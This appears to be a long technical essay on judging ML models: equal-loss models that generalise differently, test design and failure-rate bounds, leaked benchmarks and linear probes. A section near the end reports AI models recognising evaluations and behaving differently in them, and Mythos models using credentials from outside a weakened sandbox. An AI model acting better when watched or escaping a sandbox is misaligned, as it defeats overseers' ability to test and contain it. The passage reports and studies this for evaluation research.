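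Among the two-layer and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the disputed strings, but about a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. This fits *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), which predicts that a transformer can handle nested brackets well even if it spreads its attention evenly over the string. The absence of a recognisable pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

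A harder test is to predict the behaviour of models that played no part in fitting the predictor. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so 0.5 is chance:

| Information used | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
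| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Inspecting a model helped predict its behaviour on unseen strings, but predictions based on earlier tests of models with the same settings were more accurate. Inspection was more useful when no models with those settings had been tested.

The heads that predict nesting don't always help to produce it. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On disputed strings, models with heads that picked out the rule-breaking positions became worse at nesting, while models with heads that attended to the remaining positions became better at it. The improvement appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on disputed strings. A quarter of the heads that had looked like the second type on ordinary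 strings behaved like the first type on disputed ones.

Li and colleagues found a similar but weaker relation in 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the sentence structure moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't". The models differed almost only in their random seeds, and all were perfect on sentences where both rules give the same question. The published figures imply that about 76% of the models with a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary followed the structural rule, compared with 40% of those without one.

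### Changing the rule through the data

Wang and Murfet changed which bracket rule models learn without showing them any disputed strings. Since Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) when losses are equal, they looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one kind of solution more than that of the other, and found two types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`.
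- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for most of the string, as in `))()`.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data gives a network no direct information about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet nevertheless got very different results when they trained 100 three-layer models on each version of the data:

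| Training data | Average share of disputed strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. The other averages are harder to interpret because a model can reject some disputed strings and accept others. For example, an average of 49.7% does not mean that half the models learned nesting.

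The experiment is good evidence that the mix of training examples influences which rule a model learns, even when every example fits both rules. It is weaker evidence for the LLC explanation. As intended, the almost nested strings raised the estimated LLC of nesting models and left that of counting models nearly unchanged. The almost equal strings were meant to shift models towards nesting by raising the LLC of counting models. The shift occurred, but the strings lowered the estimated LLC of all models, and most for those that nest. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method may not be accurate for changes to the data this large, because it assumes very small ones.

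### A hundred nearly equal language models

This kind of disagreement can arise even when no strings are removed from the dataset. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the 100 BERT models from the section on training paths, which judge whether one sentence follows from another and differ only in their random seed. On ordinary test sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same answer on an average of 93% of the sentence pairs.

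The researchers then tested the models on the trick questions that reuse words from the first sentence. Guessing would score 50%:

| Type of pair | Example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The dog saw the cat. / The cat saw the dog. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The dog by the cat saw the birds. / The birds saw the cat. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The dogs saw the cat that the bird chased. / The cat saw the bird. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
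| Conjunction | The dogs saw the cat and the bird. / The cat saw the bird. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The dog was seen by the cat. / The dog saw the cat. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

These scores need to be read together with those for pairs in which the second sentence does follow. The models scored between 93% and 98% on those pairs, largely because they tend to answer "follows" whenever the words overlap. In the row for passives, all 100 models failed, which shows that models can agree with each other and still be wrong.

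McCoy and colleagues compared accuracy, not loss, and models with equal accuracy can differ somewhat in loss. They think the loss surface has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine which one a model ends up in. The loss barriers that Juneja and colleagues later measured between the same models partly support this view.

Those barriers separated 12 of the 100 models from the rest. If 12% of training runs lead to a different strategy, someone who trains five models has a 53% chance of missing it. They would need to train 24 models for a 95% chance of seeing it.

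### Equal pre-training loss, unequal transfer

Models with equal loss can also differ in how useful they are for later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this by training models on artificial text to fill in a hidden token from the rest of the sentence. They knew the process that generated the text, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to nearly reach it. To measure transfer to later tasks, they mostly trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, to recover facts about how each sentence was generated, such as its grammatical structure.

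They found three ways to get nearly equal loss and unequal transfer:

1. **Train for longer.** After the loss had levelled off, performance on later tasks kept improving.
2. **Use a larger model.** At almost the same loss, larger models scored 2 to 7 percentage points higher, depending on the kind of text.
3. **Change the training method.** The researchers added a training objective meant to damage transfer without affecting the loss.

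For the third comparison, they used transformers with 235 million weights and text from a random grammar. They also calculated how well a probe would do with a hypothetical model whose activations are simply the correct probabilities for the hidden token:

| Model | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196 nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to damage transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
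| Correct probabilities as activations | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The remaining loss gap of 0.002 nats between the first two models can't explain why one transfers better than the other, since the hypothetical model has the lowest loss and the worst transfer. A model can predict text perfectly even if other information is hard to read from its activations.

Flatness predicted transfer better than loss did. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all curvatures. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7%, while the model given damaging training had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. As models grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and the score rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

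They also offer an explanation. Even a perfect model of text has a positive loss, so the gradients from individual batches don't vanish at the minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this noise slowly carries the weights along the set of perfect solutions towards a lower trace. The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or about a million for a learning rate η of 0.001. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, whereas the experiments used a version of Adam.

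Flatness provably leads to better transfer in one toy task. A one-layer network has to fill in a missing bracket in a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do this with two neurons that compute the difference between the two counts, or with many random neurons that in effect memorise the strings. The flattest solution is the one that counts, and it also works on strings with unequal counts. A preference for counting helps in this task but would hurt a network that has to check whether brackets are nested correctly.

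The comparison between flatness and loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose models with nearly equal loss, so loss had little chance to predict anything. Longer training, larger models and a different objective could also each affect flatness and transfer separately. The image and language models in the section on curvature showed no reliable benefit from flatness on unfamiliar data, and Liu and colleagues mostly tested transfer on text from the same source as the training text. It is well supported that models with the same loss can transfer differently, but much less certain that flatness is the reason.

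### Loss and later performance in 2026

Real text is too varied for current models to reach the lowest possible loss, so it wasn't clear how much these results matter in practice. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar effect in language models with up to four billion weights. They varied only the weight decay during pre-training and then fine-tuned the models on new tasks. For one version of OLMo-2 with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens, the loss before fine-tuning was:

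| Weight decay | 0.1 (the usual setting) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text, in nats | 2.609 | 2.621 | 2.706 |

After fine-tuning on reasoning problems, both models with stronger weight decay did better than the model with the usual amount, and a weight decay of 0.3 gave the best result. The difference between losses of 2.609 and 2.706 is substantial, because the model with the higher loss gives the correct tokens about 9% less probability on average (geometric mean). So a model that was clearly worse at predicting text was a better starting point for fine-tuning.

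Han and colleagues also found that sentiment and topic were easier to read from the activations of models with stronger weight decay, which may explain why these models adapt better. That explanation rests on a correlation, and this group contained only four models. Across all their experiments, models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning.

Models with different architectures can also rank differently on loss and on benchmarks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compares two models of a standard design, each with about three billion weights. One had 128 layers and a width of 2,048, and the other had 512 layers and a width of 1,024. The wide model reached a lower training loss, but the two models' average benchmark scores were close, and the deep model did better on GSM8K and MMLU. The models also trained with different learning rates, so depth may not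 be the only cause.

A new architecture can also improve loss and benchmark scores together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts representations of several upcoming tokens at once in addition to the next token. After training on the same data as OLMo-3-7B, its loss was 0.091 nats lower and its average benchmark score 2.45 points higher, though it also has more weights (8.9 billion). These figures don't show whether the two models would perform equally at equal loss. The new model reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51% of the training tokens, and its developers have released regular checkpoints, so others could compare the two at that point. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the learning rate is usually higher partway through training than at the end.

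The strongest evidence for judging models by their loss comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 to 600 million weights on fresh text, on repeated text, and on text mixed with paraphrases of itself. When they plotted average benchmark performance against loss on new text, the results from all sizes and all three kinds of data fell on a single curve. They conclude that loss on new text is enough to predict a model's abilities, however it was trained.

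That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. All the models shared one source of text, one architecture and one optimiser, and none were fine-tuned. The researchers also chose the weight decay and learning rate that gave the lowest loss, which excludes the kind of model that Han and colleagues found to be better than its loss suggests. Finally, the curve covers a wide range of losses. According to the formula that Qin and colleagues fitted, going from 14 million to 600 million weights lowers the lowest achievable loss by about 1.3 nats. Differences of a few hundredths of a nat, like some of those in the weight decay experiment, would be hard to see on such a plot.

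### When the loss is a good guide

The results are compatible because a benchmark average is more closely tied to the loss than a choice between rules is. Suppose two models differ in their predictions on a share f of the tokens, and their losses on those tokens differ by an average of Δ nats. Their overall losses then differ by fΔ. Broad abilities such as vocabulary, grammar and common facts affect many tokens, so models that are better at them usually have a clearly lower loss. For the two bracket rules, f is zero, so even a perfect measurement of the loss couldn't distinguish them. In ordinary text, f is often tiny rather than zero, but the loss is still little help in practice, as the section on loss curves showed for rare behaviour.

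Differences between models can also cancel in the average loss, as in the example of code and other text in the section on loss curves. A wide model could have a lower average loss than a deep one and still be much worse at reasoning. This is less likely between models with the same architecture, data and optimiser, which probably improve at different skills in a similar order. For such models, a lower loss is good evidence of better average performance, especially if the gap is large compared with the variation between random seeds.

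Two models could agree on every token and still adapt differently to fine-tuning. The loss depends only on the outputs, while the result of fine-tuning depends on the activations and on how the weights respond to further training. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune should therefore briefly fine-tune several candidates, including some with slightly worse loss, and compare the results. Han and colleagues would have discarded their best starting point if they had kept only the model with the lowest loss.

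## Testing what a model does

The bracket networks looked alike, and so did the 100 BERT models, until researchers tried inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. Such a test uses only a model's outputs, so how much it can show depends on which inputs the tester chooses and how many.

### Designing a test that separates explanations

1. State the claim, including the version of the model, the kind of input and the failure rate that would matter.
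2. List other explanations for the behaviour seen so far, and write down what each predicts for new inputs.
3. Build inputs on which these predictions differ.
4. Fix the number of trials and the scoring rules before looking at any results.
5. Run every input several times and in several wordings.
6. Report the result with an interval.

In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) describe an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1. The pull towards the centre could weaken with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grow in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. If both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, the two laws predict the same circle with the same timing, so even an endless, perfect recording of this orbit can't show which law holds.

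Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the two laws, because at that distance gravity pulls with strength 1/4 and the spring with strength 2. At time 0.4 the object is at distance 1.980 under gravity and 1.842 under the spring. If the measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single release will favor the wrong law about a quarter of the time. Averaging 12 releases reduces this to less than 1%. The closer the two predictions are, the more releases are needed.

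The same approach works for claims about following instructions. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in robots, includes episodes that state which norms apply. A model could pass these by following custom and ignoring the stated norms, so *LUDIUS* also tested the models with the norms reversed. Of 57 passes under the original norms, 56 remained passes under the reversed ones. This is good evidence that the models used the stated norms, although with so few cases the 95% interval for the failure rate reaches 9%.

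Scoring errors limit what a test can detect. In some *LUDIUS* episodes, a language model acts as judge. Its verdicts were all the same when it scored 273 episodes a second time, but they matched the majority of three people on only about 90% of the sampled items. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of good answers, and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Then 10,000 trials produce about 100 false reports and one correct one, so people have to check the reported failures.

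Fixing the rules in advance prevents a tester from stopping when the results look good. Someone who checks for a significant difference after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as one appears, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. The test should also exclude the questions used to tune the procedure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect which facts models can produce, set aside 40 questions for calibration and froze the 1,500 in its benchmark.

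The version matters because developers keep changing their models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. A product can also contain more than one model. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When these safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, a different Claude model answers, and a tester who doesn't notice will score the wrong model.

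### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model fails on a random fraction p of inputs. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. No failures in 10,000 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but showing that it is below one in a million would take three million clean trials. A few failures raise the bound only gradually:

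| Failures in 10,000 trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound per 10,000 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| Failures still possible in a billion uses | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 1.05 million | 1.7 million |

The trials have to be independent. Running 100 prompts 100 times each also gives 10,000 answers, but if failure depends only on the prompt, this counts as 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

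The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose one use in a thousand is of an unusual kind on which the model fails 10% of the time. That would cause 100,000 failures in a billion uses. A random sample of 10,000 uses would contain about ten of these inputs, and the chance of seeing no failure among them is 37%. If the test leaves out this kind of input, no number of trials will reveal the problem. A thousand prompts of the unusual kind would almost certainly expose it, so it helps to divide the expected uses into kinds and test each one separately.

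Testers can also actively search for failures. *Where World Models Break* (2026) does this for networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. When the method finds an input that produces a bad prediction, it checks whether the failure recurs on that input and on new inputs nearby. Persistent failures are more useful to find than isolated ones because they are more likely to occur in normal use.

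A search for inputs that make a model fail can prove that a failure exists, but it can't measure how often the model fails in normal use, because it selects inputs for being bad. If the search finds nothing, a different or longer one might still find a failure. Some planted behaviours provably can't be found with any feasible number of queries.

### Being right every time

A benchmark usually reports the share of questions that a model gets right on one try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured consistency as well. Their 544 questions are easy for people (one asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them) and come in families of four close variants. They tested 18 models, and the best five scored as follows:

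| What counts as success | Score of the best five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Right every time, across repeats and variants | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

The perfect score supports the claim that these models can do the tasks. The bottom row is the relevant result for anyone who plans to let a model work unchecked.

With four tries at each of four variants, a model that makes random errors in 3% of its answers would complete only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families without a mistake. The best models completed 86%, so their errors must cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

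Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. This makes the benchmark good at exposing weaknesses, but these scores are not failure rates for easy questions in general, and ordinary users will see fewer errors.

The wording of a prompt can change a result even when the task stays the same. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how unusual models' invented alien creatures are. Rewording the prompt changed the scores and only partly preserved the ranking of the models, so the paper recommends always using the exact prompt. Using the same prompt makes results comparable, but a claim about a model should hold for more than one phrasing, so it is better to test several and report how much the results vary.

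### Leaked tests

A model may score well on a test because its training data contained the questions and their answers. If a share c of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right, its score will be c + (1 − c)a, where a is its true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 60% will score 70% if 25% of the questions leaked.

A leak shows up as a lower score on new questions of the same kind. Kelly and colleagues wrote their starting questions from scratch and published only about a fifth of the benchmark, roughly 109 questions, and kept the other 435 private. If a future model scored 92% on the public part and 80% on the private part, the gap would be nearly four standard errors, treating the questions as independent. A gap of 90% to 86% would be only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because a model tends to get the variants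 within a family all right or all wrong.

Another check is to alter a detail in the question so that the correct answer changes. A model that has memorised the original question will tend to give the old answer. Evaluators with access to the model's probabilities can also compare its loss on the exact test text with its loss on paraphrases. An unusually low loss on the original wording suggests that the text was in the training data.

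None of these checks detects whether a model has trained on many questions like those on the test without seeing the test itself. Such a model's score accurately reflects how well it answers new questions of that type, but is weak evidence of the broader ability the test was meant to measure.

### Abilities that a prompt doesn't draw out

A test score can also understate a model's ability. Calderon and colleagues got models to recall many more facts by letting them reason before answering. The best prompt also differs between models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes advice from the model's launch that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5. Someone who reuses an old prompt to compare Fable 5 with an earlier model may therefore underestimate Fable 5.

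To avoid underestimating a model's ability, a tester should try several prompts, add worked examples, allow more reasoning, and provide the tools that a real user would have. If the score keeps rising with each improvement, the latest score is only a lower bound on the ability. But the tester should choose the best prompt using questions that are not in the final test, because the highest score may be partly luck. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent, the highest score on a 100-question test will be about 59% on average.

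In light fine-tuning, the tester trains the model briefly on a few examples that show the desired kind of answer, then tests it on other problems. A large gain from examples too few or too simple to teach the skill is good evidence that the model already had it. The more examples the tester uses, the more likely the training itself taught the skill. As a control, the tester can give the same examples to an untrained copy of the network, because anything the copy learns equally well came from the examples.

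### A test that fine-tuned a network on forces

The orbit network from the first section predicted positions well but forces poorly. On new orbits, it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. To test it on forces, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it with the true forces at only 1% of the points in orbits from our solar system.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 simulated solar systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Symbolic regression produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not contain the distance. For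 a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in every sample.

The comparison shows that the task was feasible and that symbolic regression works on good predictions. But it doesn't show what symbolic regression returns for bad predictions, and fitting formulas to noisy predictions would also produce a different formula each time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the fine-tuned network did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied a separate law to each sample.

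Vafa and colleagues found a clearer alternative explanation in a network trained on records of Othello games. When they fine-tuned it to reproduce the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict which moves were legal, which was all its original training required.

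Two replies dispute what the orbit experiment shows. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that fits ellipses has a good model of the orbits, but that the model is Kepler's rather than Newton's. Their ellipse-fitting networks, which received 100 past positions, made better forecasts than their force-based ones, which received two. Choosing the network with the best forecasts would therefore have favored the less Newtonian one. But Liu and colleagues trained these networks themselves, on continuous coordinates, so the result doesn't establish that the original network used ellipses.

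Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to fine-tuning itself, because it changes the network that it is supposed to measure. They compared it with a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations that researchers fit while leaving the network's weights alone. The table gives the correlation with the true values under conditions absent from the original training:

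| Method | Force in planetary orbits | Energy in a simulated supernova |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, network unchanged | 0.91 | About 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 0.71 |

In the orbit network, fine-tuning seems to have destroyed useful information. The fine-tuning data in this replication contained only one value for the star's mass, and afterwards it was harder to read a planet's speed and distance from the activations. The supernova networks predicted the explosion poorly and encoded little about its energy, but after fine-tuning, one of them estimated the energy fairly well.

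So a network's performance after fine-tuning doesn't prove whether it had the knowledge beforehand. The linear readout shows that the activations contain information about force. That doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues, who asked whether the network relies on this information when it learns a new task from little data. A more direct test would leave the weights unchanged and use an orbit for which the two rules give different forecasts, such as one with a collision halfway through.

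In practice, it is best to test the performance one needs. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, measured both forces and long forecasts, and warn that a better readout of a physical quantity doesn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable. In one experiment, they trained two networks to predict the next moment of a swinging pendulum, then ran each for 400 steps on its own predictions. The typical error in the angle was about 13 degrees for the network that calculated the motion from a learned energy function and about 50 degrees for the other. Small errors accumulate over a long run, so testing single steps would not have been enough to choose between the networks.

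### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Suppose it recognises a share s of the tests and never fails those, and fails the rest at the same rate r as in real use. The measured failure rate is then (1 − s)r. If the model passes all 10,000 trials, the upper bound on r is about 0.0003/(1 − s). For s = 90%, this allows 3 million failures in a billion uses, compared with 300,000 if the model recognises none of the tests. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no bound on r.

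This has already made some tests unusable. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on testing the model. Anthropic tested the model in three kinds of extreme scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The company chose not to report the full results because in all three kinds the model often wrote that it was being tested.

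Newer models say more often that they might be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than earlier models, and its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. In November 2026 Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

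What a model writes reveals only part of this. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 notes that the model doesn't always put its awareness of a test into words. There are figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its system card. An analysis of activations suggested that the model considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Broken down by turn, the results were:

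| Sign that the model recognised a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Only in the activations | 6.5% |
| Only in the text | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have found about one in seven of the clear cases. Rates per turn and per transcript are easy to confuse. If each turn independently had a 7% chance of showing recognition, about 30% of five-turn conversations would show it at least once.

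At s = 29%, the upper bound rises only from 300,000 to about 420,000 failures in a billion uses. That calculation is too optimistic if the model recognises some kinds of test more easily than others. Extreme scenarios probably look the most artificial, and failures in them would do the most harm.

A model can recognise a test without changing the behaviour that matters. Digital Applied (2026) summarises an example from the system card for Fable 5. In coding tasks where gaming the grader was a particular risk, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes. The model presented its work differently as a result, for example by adding hedges, but its code did not change.

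When a model does better on a test, it can be hard to tell whether it behaves better or is better at recognising the test. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced the most suspicion that it was being tested. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate (3.3%) but voiced less suspicion, which suggests that a model can have a low rate without often remarking that it is being tested, though recognising the test without saying so could still have lowered its rate.

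A direct way to check whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test is to suppress that recognition. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks for activations that represent being in a test, suppresses them and studies the effect on the model. If misbehaviour becomes more common, the earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Suppression could also disrupt the model in other ways, so the experiment needs a control that changes unrelated activations by the same amount. If behaviour stays the same, that is reassuring only if the suppression removed the recognition, because other activations may also represent it.

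## Probing a model's activations

To suppress a model's recognition of a test, researchers first have to find the activations that represent it. They usually do this with a probe, a classifier that works on activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations at one place in the network (for example, one layer's output at the last token), w is a list with one weight per activation, and b is an offset. To get w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. If s is positive, the probe predicts that the property is present.

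### Fitting a linear probe

1. Collect inputs with and without the property, often labelled by a behavioural test. Run the model on them and save the activations.
2. For each layer, find the w and b that best separate the two classes. Logistic regression does this by turning the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and minimising the loss on the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.
3. Choose the layer and the size of the penalty on validation data, which the fitting didn't use.
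4. Test the chosen probe on held-out data of another kind, such as other topics or another way of producing the property.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes for deception. They presented the same factual statement as Gemma 2 9B's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe used the average activations in layer 20 to identify which instruction came before the statement. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

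High accuracy on the training examples does not show that a probe has found information about the labels in the activations. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and we have 2,000 examples, labelled +1 or −1. A probe with weights w separates them perfectly if w·hᵢ = yᵢ for every example i, where hᵢ is the example's activations and yᵢ is its label. This is a system of 2,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the examples are in general position, meaning here that no example is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every choice of labels. A probe can therefore fit random labels with 100% accuracy, though it will get only about half of any new ones right. Even with 8,194 examples, a linear probe can fit half of all possible labellings.

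### Control tasks

Accuracy on new examples can mislead too, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise words could memorise each word's part of speech. It would then do well on new sentences even if the model had learned no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every word a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. For activations from ELMo, an older language model, the results were:

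| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

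The control also has flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, which makes the control much simpler than the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prompting the model for the tags gave 74% accuracy on random tags, although other tests suggested that this method learns little by itself. Accuracy on random tags may therefore depend on the model as well as the probe.

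A good control tests for the shortcut that a particular probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

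### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to read a property off the activations. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The fewer bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, the more clearly the activations encode them. One version works as follows:

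1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. With 45 possible tags, each takes log₂ 45, or 5.5 bits.
2. Sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe to encode the next, larger block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.014 bits for p = 0.99.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

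A pattern that the probe picks up from a few examples saves bits on all the later ones, while memorising word by word remains expensive for a long time. On ELMo, with a probe that has two hidden layers, real and random tags compare like this:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
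| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

At the input layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov also found that the number of bits changed little with probe size, so this method needs less tuning than selectivity does.

### Present, used, or only correlated

People cite accurate probes in support of three different claims, which need different evidence:

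| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the property | Better results on new data than with control labels or an untrained network |
| The model uses this information | Changing the activations changes the output as predicted |
| The probe reads this property and not a correlate | Good results on inputs where the property and its correlates come apart |

The XOR network from the first section shows how much the first two claims can differ. In set 1, the two hidden activations are 0.91 and 1.00 when both inputs are 0, 0.02 and 0.89 when one input is 1, and 0.00 and 0.10 when both are 1. A linear probe that subtracts both activations from 2 gives 0.09, 1.09 and 1.90, so its output nearly equals the number of 1s in the input.

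To test whether a network uses what a probe finds, researchers move the activations along the probe's direction, from h to h + αw, and let the network finish its computation. Here that means adding the same amount to both activations. We can infer from the printed outputs that the output neuron multiplies the two activations by about −8.9 and 8.7, so the output depends mostly on their difference, and equal changes nearly cancel. Adding 0.3 to both lowers the probe's count, which depends on their sum, by 0.6 but changes the output for the input (1, 0) by less than 0.01.

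This doesn't show that the number of 1s is irrelevant to the output, because an edit along w tests only one direction. Replacing both activations with those from the input (1, 1) does change the answer, because it changes the difference as well as the sum.

### The Othello experiments

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The network received only lists of moves, with no board, and learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. It did almost as well on games with an opening left out of its training data, so it can't have memorised whole games.

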